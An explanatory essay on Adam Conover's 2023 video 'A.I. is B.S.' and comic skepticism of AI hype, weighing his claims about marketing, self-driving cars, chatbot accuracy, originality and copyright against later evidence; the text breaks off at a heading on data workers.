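# Adam Conover's "A.I. is B.S." and comic skepticism of AI hype and doom

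## The video, its maker and its audience

"A.I. is B.S." is a 25-minute video essay that the American comedian Adam Conover published on YouTube in spring 2023. He argues that technology companies oversell weak AI products, take other people's work to build them, and gain from the public's fear of superintelligent machines.

Most of the products he had in mind are generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound resembling the human-made material in its training data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Data workers, often poorly paid, label, filter and correct the material these systems learn from. AI hype means claims about what AI can do, or soon will, that go beyond the evidence and help to sell products or shares.

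Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Existential risk from AI, informally called "doom", is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. AI-risk commentators are researchers and writers who publicly argue that this risk is serious. Critics like Conover would rather discuss present harms, the damage that AI products already do through false information, bias, unpaid use of people's work and bad working conditions. Many of them also make the distraction argument, that talk of doom draws attention and resources away from those harms.

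### Conover and his monologues

Conover grew up on Long Island, the son of a marine biologist and a botanist. He earned a philosophy degree at Bard College and has described himself as the only member of his family without a doctorate. He became known through *Adam Ruins Everything*, which ran on truTV from 2015 to 2019. *Adam Conover*, an interview from Nobody's Ever Asked Me That (2026), describes his character on the show as a lightly fictionalized version of himself, a pedantic know-it-all who debunked a different misconception each week. *The G Word*, his six-part Netflix series about the US government for the Obamas' production company, came out in 2022. Since 2019 he has also hosted *Factually!*, a podcast of long interviews with experts. He sits on the board of the Writers Guild of America West and helped negotiate for it during the 2023 writers' strike.

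Conover's YouTube monologues began in October 2022 with an attack on Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the clothing company Patagonia, whom the press was praising for giving his company away. In the interview *Adam Conover on the myth of good billionaires*, he told The A.V. Club that he had known of earlier cases in which a billionaire used a charity to avoid taxes while keeping control, found one or two journalists who had written slightly critical pieces about Chouinard, and turned the material into a script. Videos on Elon Musk and on corporate mergers came next. "A.I. is B.S." takes much the same approach, asking who makes money from a flattering story that rich people tell about themselves. He also pursued the subject on *Factually!*, notably with the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru.

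### Spring 2023

The video came out during a rush of AI news. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by January the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In February Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and the chatbot's replies to a *New York Times* reporter soon included a statement that it wanted to be alive. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger language model, in mid-March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

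The video's exact release date is uncertain. An undated entry on Conover's website, between posts of February 15 and July 5, 2023, describes the video as released a few weeks earlier. Its content narrows the range a little. According to GeekTyrant's *Adam Conover Talks About Problems with A.I. in New Video*, Conover discusses ethicists whom Google and Microsoft had dismissed, and Microsoft's dismissals became news only in mid-March.

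Conover says artificial intelligence is a real field of computer science that has made major strides. His target is "AI" as a marketing term, which he says companies attach to barely functional products to raise their share price. He argues that profit alone does not satisfy technology investors, so a company must persuade them that it owns something disruptive enough to dominate an industry. These promises, he says, then frighten people into thinking that a superintelligent machine is close. In *Video Brutally Takes Down the AI Hype Wave*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré quotes him calling this fear "a tech bro fantasy" meant to distract from the real danger. That danger, according to Conover, is that companies lie about "broken tech" to push people into "a worse version of things we already have", while stealing the work of real people.

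Neither Conover's website nor the articles about the video give its view count or the channel's current subscriber total. In February 2023, Conover reported that his first two monologues had drawn millions of views within days and brought him half a million new subscribers. He later told The A.V. Club that the Chouinard video alone had brought in that many within a week. By either account, the AI monologue went out to a large audience that had come for attacks on billionaires.

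The press coverage was friendly and light. Harrison Dupré wrote that the video "goes pretty hard", with one mild reservation about Conover's view of chatbots as glorified autocorrect. GeekTyrant, a blog about film and games, recommended the video and agreed with Conover that some AI is useful. Neither writer set out to check his claims.

His tone was not typical of the platform, judging by *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos about AI. It found that the popular conversation is more about adopting AI than resisting it, and that it focuses on immediate and personal matters. Conover also focuses on such matters, but he does not share the tendency toward adoption.

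### Ridicule as a way of arguing

In one of the video's jokes, Conover imagines that in a couple of years an insurer's AI billing department will refuse to pay for a visit to the health plan's AI therapist. He grants two of the industry's promises, automated administration and automated therapy, and asks the audience whether anybody would want the result. Philosophers call this a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that accepts a claim and then draws out a consequence nobody can accept. The argument bears only on whether the products are desirable, since the AI therapist in the joke could still be very good at therapy.

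Emily Bender, who teaches at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, defend ridicule as a deliberate method. They wrote *The AI Con*, a book against AI hype. In the 404 Media podcast interview *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, they discuss why ridicule succeeds in keeping big tech's claims in check.

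The reasoning is probably that hype depends partly on deference. When a company announces that its machine is close to thinking, it encourages people to treat its engineers as the only ones qualified to discuss it. Laughing at the claim rejects that deference, which a serious point-by-point rebuttal partly accepts. Mockery also takes little effort, which matters when companies can make grand claims faster than researchers can examine them, and it is open to people who could never audit a language model but can tell when a sales pitch is silly.

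Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, is named after *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy whose characters heckle bad films. On it, they pick apart articles, company statements and recordings aloud. Hanna has opened the show by offering listeners "catharsis in this age of AI hype". The word is candid, because catharsis is for people who already agree and doesn't require anyone to change their mind.

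The method's weakness is that mockery can dismiss a claim without testing it. In May 2026 Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, criticized a panel about existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. The episode's description calls the panel a stop on his "descent into doomerism". Six months later the description of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) referred to "AI safety" grifters, with the quotation marks in the original. Such wording characterizes the people who hold a view before the listener has heard it. The Sanders episode does run for more than an hour, with a technology-policy researcher as guest, so it has plenty of room for argument as well as name-calling.

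A rough check on such a joke is whether it would be just as funny if the claim it mocks were true. Conover's line about autocorrect would be. He is right that language models predict text, but that doesn't settle how good their answers are, which somebody has to find out by testing the models.

John Oliver covered the same subject on his HBO news satire some weeks before Conover, in Last Week Tonight's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which aired on February 26. He uses jokes for a different purpose, mostly to give viewers a rest between explanations. He describes how programs learn from data, why engineers often cannot say how a program reached its result, and how one skin-cancer detector came to associate rulers with malignancy because photographs of tumors often include a ruler for scale. He is impressed by software that detects early signs of Parkinson's disease in a person's voice.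 Oliver classed every existing program, including ChatGPT, as "narrow AI", fit for one task or a small set of related ones. That label no longer suits a language model that people use for legal drafts, computer code and mathematics.

Oliver said there were more immediate dangers, and opportunities, to discuss before the apocalypse. Conover also puts present harms first, but he says somebody designed the fear of doom, while Oliver treats it as premature. Evidence about the machines could support Oliver's view, but Conover's also needs evidence about people's motives, which is much harder to get. Oliver returned to generative AI in Last Week Tonight's *AI Slop* (2025), which has a narrower subject, the AI-made content filling up the internet and the harm it can do.

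### The Orb

Conover's own motives came into question in May 2025, when critics attacked him for publishing a paid video promoting the Orb, an eye-scanning device. He deleted the video. The Orb gives people a digital proof that they are human, with some cryptocurrency as a reward. It belongs to World, formerly Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency and identity company fronted by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. Garbage Day's *Sam Altman wants your eyeballs* (2025) describes World's pitch that AI has become so pervasive that people now need such a proof to trust one another online.

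Garbage Day, a newsletter about internet culture, guessed that World had duped Conover, but his own account was harsher. The A.V. Club's *Adam Conover apologizes for becoming a "crypto shill"* reports that he made a second video, thanked the people who had yelled at him, called himself "humiliated", and said he had gone for "easy money". He said he did not really know why he had done it, but suggested he might have thought he was smarter than World and could subtly mock the company while taking its cash. He turned down the payment and used most of the apology to attack the product, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting about villagers around the world who were paid paltry sums for scans of their eyes. The A.V. Club was unsure this would make up for his lost credibility.

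It was ironic for Conover, a critic of technology, to take money from World, a technology company, to promote it in one video. The irony is greater because World's pitch closely matches a pattern he had described in 2023, in which a businessman sells AI and then sells protection against the worry that AI creates.

None of this makes "A.I. is B.S." wrong, because whether chatbots worked in 2023 does not depend on who offered Conover money two years later. Likewise, if AI companies gain when people believe something about AI, that is a good reason to check the belief but a poor reason to call it false. Conover also cannot work out why he made one advertisement, so perhaps he should be slower to say that an industry designed a fear to distract people.

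Conover also has more ordinary incentives. A monologue "lives or dies by the algorithm", he told The A.V. Club, so he looks for topics that will make people click, and he said that YouTube could pay him as much as television had. His union's members have a direct stake in how studios use AI. But money does not explain everything he makes. Fuster (2026) reports in *Adam Conover Talks His Self-Released Stand-Up Special* that Conover spent tens of thousands of dollars of his own money on the special he released in October 2026, and that he accepts it may earn him nothing.

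### What he has said since

Conover's view of AI itself has changed very little. Factually!'s *The A.I. Bubble is Bursting with Ed Zitron*, an interview with a journalist who has long criticized the industry, covered its finances. The episode's description presents AI as costly, unreliable and limited, with ChatGPT burning cash for little return and companies about to run out of training data. Factually! returned to the subject in 2025 with *Debunking AI's "Existential Risk" with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor, a doctoral student there, argue that AI is a "normal technology" rather than a coming superintelligence. Factually! called their essay "rational and evidence-based" and complained that most answers about the existential threat were "completely hypothetical". Conover still rejected the fear, but he now had academic guests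 to make a more careful case against it than "tech bro fantasy".

His next monologue on the subject, "Welp, everyone HATES A.I.", appeared on June 4, 2026. In it he mentions that he taught himself HTML and designed web pages as a teenager. What seems to be the audio version, Factually!'s *Here's Proof EVERYONE hates A.I.*, has the tagline that everyone besides tech CEOs has been saying it, and that the CEOs are now starting to say it too. It also includes a discount offer from a sponsor, a news-comparison service. In *Tech CEOs Confused by Why Everybody Hates AI So Much*, Wilkins mocked the executives for expecting gratitude. "Everyone" is a comic exaggeration, and it fits badly with the finding of *Memes > Doom* that online video adopts AI more than it resists it.

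In 2023 Conover's main charge was that the products barely function; by 2026 his headline was that people dislike them. He has not withdrawn the first charge in the titles or descriptions of any of these episodes. The second charge does not support it, since people can hate a machine either because it fails them or because it does their job well enough for an employer to let them go.

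## Do AI companies oversell what their products can do?

In 2023 Conover argued that AI products barely function, and he gave four reasons. Companies use "AI" as a marketing term to raise their share prices. Self-driving cars have already shown that such promises fail. A language model imitates text, so it cannot do the job of a search engine. And such programs cannot think of anything new. The press quoted him mostly on marketing. The fullest outline of his other points comes from ChatTube, a service that summarizes YouTube videos automatically, so the points are probably his, though not in his words.

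### "AI" as a marketing term

Conover made this argument before ChatGPT existed. Earwolf's *The Real Problem with A.I. with Emily Bender* (2022) describes a June 2022 episode of his podcast about whether AI is a problem at all, or whether the trouble lies in how people use the term. The description urges listeners to resist big tech's promises and suggests that believing in the fantasy of AI could be worse than the reality.

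The video claims that companies use the term "AI" to impress investors, and ChatTube's outline lists Google, Snapchat, Spotify and BuzzFeed as examples. BuzzFeed is the clearest example. In January 2023 its share price more than doubled in a day on news that it would use OpenAI's software to help make quizzes and other content. The shares had lost all of that gain by late April, when BuzzFeed announced that it was closing its news division.

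Some later cases were worse. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed his customers' purchases. The prosecutors said workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

Conover's argument separates the marketing term from the real field of computer science too sharply, since ChatGPT came out of that field. Its basic design, the transformer, is from a 2017 research paper, and computer scientists have called such work "artificial intelligence" since the 1950s. The distinction works well for BuzzFeed, or for the guitar amps and vacuum cleaners that GeekTyrant saw companies promoting with the buzzword. OpenAI may exaggerate what its models can do, but it works in the field the term names, so the distinction fits it badly.

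AI marketing has not become more modest. Wright (2026) reports in *Comedians’ Fake Tech Ads Make Fun of ‘Slop Voice’ in AI Marketing* that two comedians, Harris Alterman and Dave Ross, put fake tech ads in New York subway stations. Alterman says the ads they were mocking have to be vague "because the product is vague". Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) takes on a grander claim, Sam Altman's announcement in August 2026 that the world is already in "the Singularity", the point at which machine progress is supposed to outrun human understanding.

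### What a falling share price shows

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, as would be expected if hype had inflated them and investors were then disappointed. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187, according to Xinhua.

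Critics had been predicting this for some time. Factually! released Conover's interview with Ed Zitron on July 3, 2024, under a title that described the bubble as bursting. The Nasdaq closed that day at about 18,190, and even after the falls of 2026 it was about a third higher. By November 2025 the worry had reached the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute. In *AI’s Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, Bateman and Zitron (2025) debated an investment boom that could end in a stock market crash and a recession.

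AI shares can be overpriced even if the technology works, because a share is a claim on future profit, and profit depends on many things besides whether the product works. But it's easy to go from thinking the shares cost too much to thinking the technology doesn't work. No Film School's *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst in Hollywood?*, for example, took from the Zitron interview the idea that AI might be a passing fad.

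A company's value can collapse even if its product does everything the company promised. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion a year and value it at 20 times that, or $200 billion. Then three rivals build equally good products, prices drop, and the company earns only $2 billion. At the same multiple, it is worth $40 billion. Shareholders have lost 80% of their money, while customers have a working product at a lower price. Something like this happened with the internet. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but people kept using the web.

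Similar worries were behind the November sell-off. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) lists financing, the returns on AI spending, and the chance that the Democrats' election victory would slow the building of data centers. Conover was probably right that the AI story had pushed prices up, but their fall is weak evidence for his other claim, that the products barely function. A Salon article (2026) on the writer Cory Doctorow's ideas for popping the bubble describes bosses replacing their workers with chatbots, which can happen even if AI stocks are overpriced.

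### Self-driving cars

Tesla is the video's main example of a failed technology promise. According to GeekTyrant, Conover says the company flatly lied in videos about its use of AI. He probably meant a 2016 promotional film, which opens with a statement that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, a senior Tesla engineer, testified that the company had staged the drive, Reuters reported in January 2023. The car followed a route mapped in advance, drivers had taken over during practice runs, and one test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself.

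Conover then moves from Tesla to self-driving in general. According to ChatTube's outline, he argues that computers cope worse than people with unfamiliar situations, so collision prevention and better cruise control are real products, while the fully autonomous car is science fiction. The argument has a sensible basis. Drivers meet many kinds of rare events, such as a mattress in the fast lane or a police officer waving cars through a red light, and a program that learns from past driving will have few examples of each.

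Yet driverless cars were already carrying passengers when the video came out. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. By its own count, it gave more than 14 million rides across several American cities in 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) examined 56.7 million miles of this driving and found about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. Most of the researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason for some caution, but the gap is large.

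Tesla's record is much closer to what Conover described. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides began in Austin in June 2025, in a handful of cars, each with an employee watching from the passenger seat. That December, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had misled buyers with the name "Autopilot".

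Waymo fits its cars with laser scanners and radar and runs them only in areas it has mapped in detail. Tesla relies on cameras and sells its software to private owners, who expect to use it anywhere. Tesla's failures are good evidence that it oversold its cars, but they do little to show that nobody could build a driverless one.

Conover's point about new situations still holds in a weaker form. When a power failure put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, while most human drivers managed to get through. Waymo explained that its software can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but that the cars had sent its remote staff more requests for confirmation than the staff could quickly answer. Self-driving cars did arrive, but they came years late and cover much less ground than their promoters promised, which is a real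 pattern of overselling.

### Predicting the next word

Conover's "autocorrect" comparison is partly right about how a language model produces text. Suppose a program has learned from texts in which "the capital of Australia is" appears ten times, followed by "Canberra" seven times, "Sydney" twice and "not" once. The program gives these words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sentence, and repeats the process for the next word. About one time in five, it will produce the false answer "Sydney" by the same procedure that produces the true one.

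A real language model calculates the probabilities from billions of adjustable numbers instead of keeping such a tally, since almost any sentence of reasonable length is new. In training, it receives a penalty for each word, equal to −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next word. With the figures above, the penalty is about 0.36 if the next word is "Canberra" and 1.61 if it is "Sydney". The training software then adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words.

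"Autocorrect" describes this first stage of training fairly well, but it leaves out the second, in which companies train the model on people's ratings of its answers and on math and programming problems that a computer can check. This makes successful answers more likely, whether or not they were common in the original text. After this training, a model can almost never write "Sydney", however many people on the internet make that mistake.

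### The stochastic parrot

The best-known name for the skeptical view of these systems comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and two co-authors. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without any reference to meaning. The paper is mostly about the consequences: the energy that large models consume, training data too vast for anybody to examine, the prejudices in that data, and readers who mistake fluent text for the words of someone who means them.

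The argument depends on a distinction between form and meaning. Form is the marks and sounds of language, and meaning connects them to the world and to what a speaker is trying to get across. Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why* and other lectures that year, explained that a language model is trained only on form, to mimic how people use language. Bender told a medical audience that the model doesn't understand language, though its mimicry makes it easy to imagine that it does.

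Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not give useful help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

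One objection is that text may contain more information about the world than the story allows. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. It had formed something like a picture of the board from form alone. Bender could answer that a list of moves completely determines an Othello position, while no amount of writing completely describes a bear. That seems fair, but it changes the question from whether a model can learn about the world from text to how much it can learn, which has to be tested by experiment. Many current models also learn from images, so "form alone"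 no longer describes them very well.

Even if the thesis is true, neither it nor the autocorrect joke settles how good a model's answers are. Bender asks when, if ever, machine-made text is safe and appropriate to use, a practical question that is more careful than Conover's charge. According to UCLA Library's (2023) announcement of one of her talks, she believes robo-lawyers, robo-therapists and robo-journalists all pose unacceptable risks because language models are "ungrounded text synthesis machines".

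### Conover's interview with Bender and Gebru

Conover interviewed both women on his podcast in Factually!'s *A.I. and Stochastic Parrots with Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru* (2023), released on April 26. The podcast network Headgum describes it as a discussion of "what everyone gets wrong about A.I." and presents the 2021 paper as the guests' credential. The episode showed anyone who knew only the monologue that researchers supported the criticism in its jokes. Gebru also had a personal stake in the story, as the best known of the ethicists who lost their jobs at Google. Emerson Collective's *Timnit Gebru is asking different questions about AI* (2023) recounts her very public departure in 2020, after which she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to work free of big tech's influence. Google maintained that she had resigned, and she says it fired her over the paper.

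The episode's description also says that even people who understand AI are in "total disagreement" about its potential impacts. This fits awkwardly with the monologue in the video, where Conover calls the fear of superintelligence "bullshit" and says no more about it. Both guests in the interview, however, were on the same side of the disagreement.

### Chatbots in place of search engines

In early 2023 Microsoft and Google were rushing to put chatbots into search. According to ChatTube's outline, Conover objects that a language model imitates its sources without being able to tell a reliable expert from a biased one, so a company that sells it as an oracle spreads misinformation. Willison (2023) recorded an example that March. Microsoft's Bing chatbot falsely told users that Google had shut down its own chatbot, Bard. Bing cited a news article about a tweet that showed Bard making the same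 false claim, which Bard had taken from a joke in an online forum.

More than a year later, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were still recommending rocks as food and glue as a pizza ingredient. Bender and Hanna (2024) discussed these errors with the information scholar Safiya Noble in *AI Overviews and Google's AdTech Empire*. *Situating Search* (2022), which Bender wrote with Chirag Shah, argues that a single fluent answer, even when it is correct, takes away the chance to see who is speaking and compare sources, which a list of links provides.

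Errors of this kind have become rarer, but how much rarer depends heavily on the model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the firm's October results, which were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

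These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly. If two models each answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a 59% rate would give about 18 false answers and decline 12 times, while the one with a 4% rate would give about one false answer and decline 29 times. That difference matters a great deal to someone using them in place of a search engine. It also counts against Conover's premise, because Argon is a language model too, and nothing about language models seems to force them to give a false answer instead of declining.

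Chatbots do worse in ordinary use than the best of those figures suggests. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reports on a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots before the November midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web. A voter would very likely have done better by checking the local election office's website. Conover's warning still holds for questions like these, where a wrong date can keep someone from voting.

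### New ideas

The last premise is that AI can only rework its training data, while people can think new thoughts. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* develops this further, arguing that intelligence does not come from mechanically recombining what came before. It says people understand old ideas well enough to take them in unexpected directions, and that AI still lacks this creative ability.

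ChatTube's outline adds that people can outwit AI with unconventional tactics, but in a famous case from February 2023, the tactic came from another computer program. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player of the board game Go, won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest Go programs by slowly encircling its stones, a plan that most human opponents would have spotted. The other program had found this plan by playing more than a million games against the one Pelrine beat.

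Mathematics is a cleaner test, because nobody can copy a proof that nobody has written. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

The conjecture is about two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. On larger grids both become very long sums, with about 2.4 quintillion terms each for a grid with 20 rows. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut, taught to every student of linear algebra, that reduces the work to a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent or shown that none exists. The new proofs rule one out by showing that the number of additions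 and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. A computer has checked versions of both proofs line by line. Lance Fortnow, who works in the field, called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

This refutes Conover's premise, which covered new ideas of every kind. The proofs count as new even though human beings posed the problem and the proofs must build on existing mathematics. Both are true of nearly every theorem that a human mathematician proves, and if they ruled out originality, hardly anyone would ever have had a new idea. Conover might still say that a comedian's originality is different, and that he has yet to hear a chatbot tell a really good joke. He may well be right, but that objection applies only to comedy.

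## Does AI take people's work without paying for it?

When Conover says AI companies are "stealing the work of real people", he could mean any of three things. Companies copy books, articles and pictures to train their models without asking or paying the people who made them. The models then produce cheap material that competes with those people's work. And some products sold as automatic depend on poorly paid data workers whom customers never see. These complaints need different remedies. A copyright ruling could help a novelist but not someone in Nairobi who labels text that other people wrote.

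Conover makes at least the first two complaints in the video. According to ChatTube's outline, he says that AI companies use people's work without paying them, and that this undercuts the journalists and artists whom ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E imitate. The outline doesn't mention data workers, but it is an automatic summary and could easily have left them out.

Conover had been interested in hidden labor for years. In Headgum's *A.I. Doesn’t Run the Internet; Exploited Humans Do, with Sarah T. Roberts*, dated December 3, 2019 (Earwolf, 2019), he interviewed Roberts, a professor of information studies at UCLA, about the people who moderate social media. After the video, he returned to the subject with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had just published their book *AI Snake Oil*. Factually! released Headgum's *Two Computer Scientists Debunk A.I. Hype with Arvind Narayanan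 and Sayash Kapoor* on October 2, 2024. According to its description, it covers cases in which supposed AI is "just low-paid human labor in disguise". The shopping app Nate, which had hidden workers in the Philippines, fits that description.

### Copying books to train a model

US law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use. Judges weigh four factors: what the copier does with the work, what kind of work it is, how much of it the copier takes, and what the copying does to the market for the original.

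Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the federal district court in San Francisco looked separately at how the company got the books and what it did with them. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. From 2024 it bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

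Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use. He called it highly "transformative", meaning that it used the books for a new purpose, and compared the model to a reader who absorbs the classics and then writes something else. He accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorized whole books. But the authors did not allege that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had ever given a user a copy of their text, and he wrote that they would have a different case if it had. He held that scanning the purchased books was also lawful, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic owned, but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the copy for training and deleted it at once.

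Conover's word therefore has some judicial support. Alsup wrote that Anthropic "preferred to steal" books to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a "legal/practice/business slog", but he was describing the downloads. Under this ruling, Anthropic would have owed the authors nothing if it had bought one used copy of every book, and authors earn no royalty on used copies.

A ruling on fair use does not settle the moral complaint. The district court accepted that Anthropic valued the books for their good writing and could have done without them by spending more, for instance on staff writers to produce examples. An Anthropic employee emailed major publishers about licenses in 2024, then let the conversations lapse. A novelist can reasonably feel wronged by a company that wanted her prose and could have asked for it but didn't.

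Anthropic settled the piracy claims before a trial on damages, and a second judge gave final approval in July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. It comes to about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train* (2026). The total is far below seven million partly because the pirate libraries held duplicates and partly because the settlement covers only books with a timely copyright registration. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

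Alsup's fair-use ruling on training is one trial judge's decision, so it does not bind other judges, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. A lawyer for Anthropic overstated the ruling's force by telling Reuters that it "remains the law today". Two days after Alsup ruled, Vince Chhabria, a judge on the same court, also ruled for the AI company in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* concludes that the two decisions leave the question to the facts of later cases.

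The judges disagreed most sharply about competition. Alsup assumed that training would lead to a great many competing books, but said that objecting to this was no different from objecting to schools teaching children to write well. Chhabria called this a bad comparison because one person with a language model can quickly produce countless competing works. He thought competition on that scale could make training unlawful in many cases. His argument is stronger, at least on the facts, because schools don't enable a single pupil to write books at anything like that rate.

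The first US appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright. Ross had trained a rival research tool on summaries of legal points written by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court calling this use "minimally transformative at best". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) says Ross could have worked from some ten million freely available court opinions but found the summaries easier.

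Brinsa warns against reading the decision as a ruling on ChatGPT, because Ross's system retrieved passages from court opinions and wrote nothing itself. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect generative AI cases to test the decision's reasoning. If courts adopt that reasoning, a company that trains on newspaper articles to sell news summaries would face more legal risk than one that trains on novels to sell a programming assistant.

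Some owners of creative work get paid because AI companies would rather not fight them. Jack Conte runs Patreon, which lets audiences pay artists directly and which Conover uses to fund his videos. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Conte's complaint that AI companies make deals with corporations such as Disney but ignore the many smaller creators whose work they also use in their models.

### Competing with the people who made it

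Conover returned to the subject of undercutting in Headgum's *Will A.I. Slop Replace the Internet?*, an interview with the journalist Jason Koebler. Its description says that mass-produced AI content is "starting to edge out actual human creators". Morgan Sung, the host of KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, likewise describes artists struggling to earn a living because clients can instead use faster, cheaper image generators, some of them trained on the artists' own work.

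Early evidence that AI takes people's work comes from *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023), which compared freelancers on the job site Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. Those in the most exposed occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month than comparable freelancers in other fields, and their monthly earnings fell by about 5%. The losses are modest, but they came within months of the release, from a chatbot much weaker than today's.

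*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how much freelance work AI could take over. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person about 11 hours and cost about $200. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The agent's score is the percentage of projects on which it passes.

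In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about 6 of 240 projects. Many failures were crude, such as damaged files or a video a few seconds long when the client had asked for several minutes. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

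A score of 41.3% means that a client could now get equally good work from a machine for a large share of these projects, which was almost never true a year earlier. The score does not measure how many freelancers have lost their jobs. The projects leave out work that needs much discussion with a client, and clients may prefer a person for reasons that evaluators never see. Conover's prediction that AI would undercut people looks much stronger than it did in 2023, but only because the products he described as broken have improved.

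### The people who label the data

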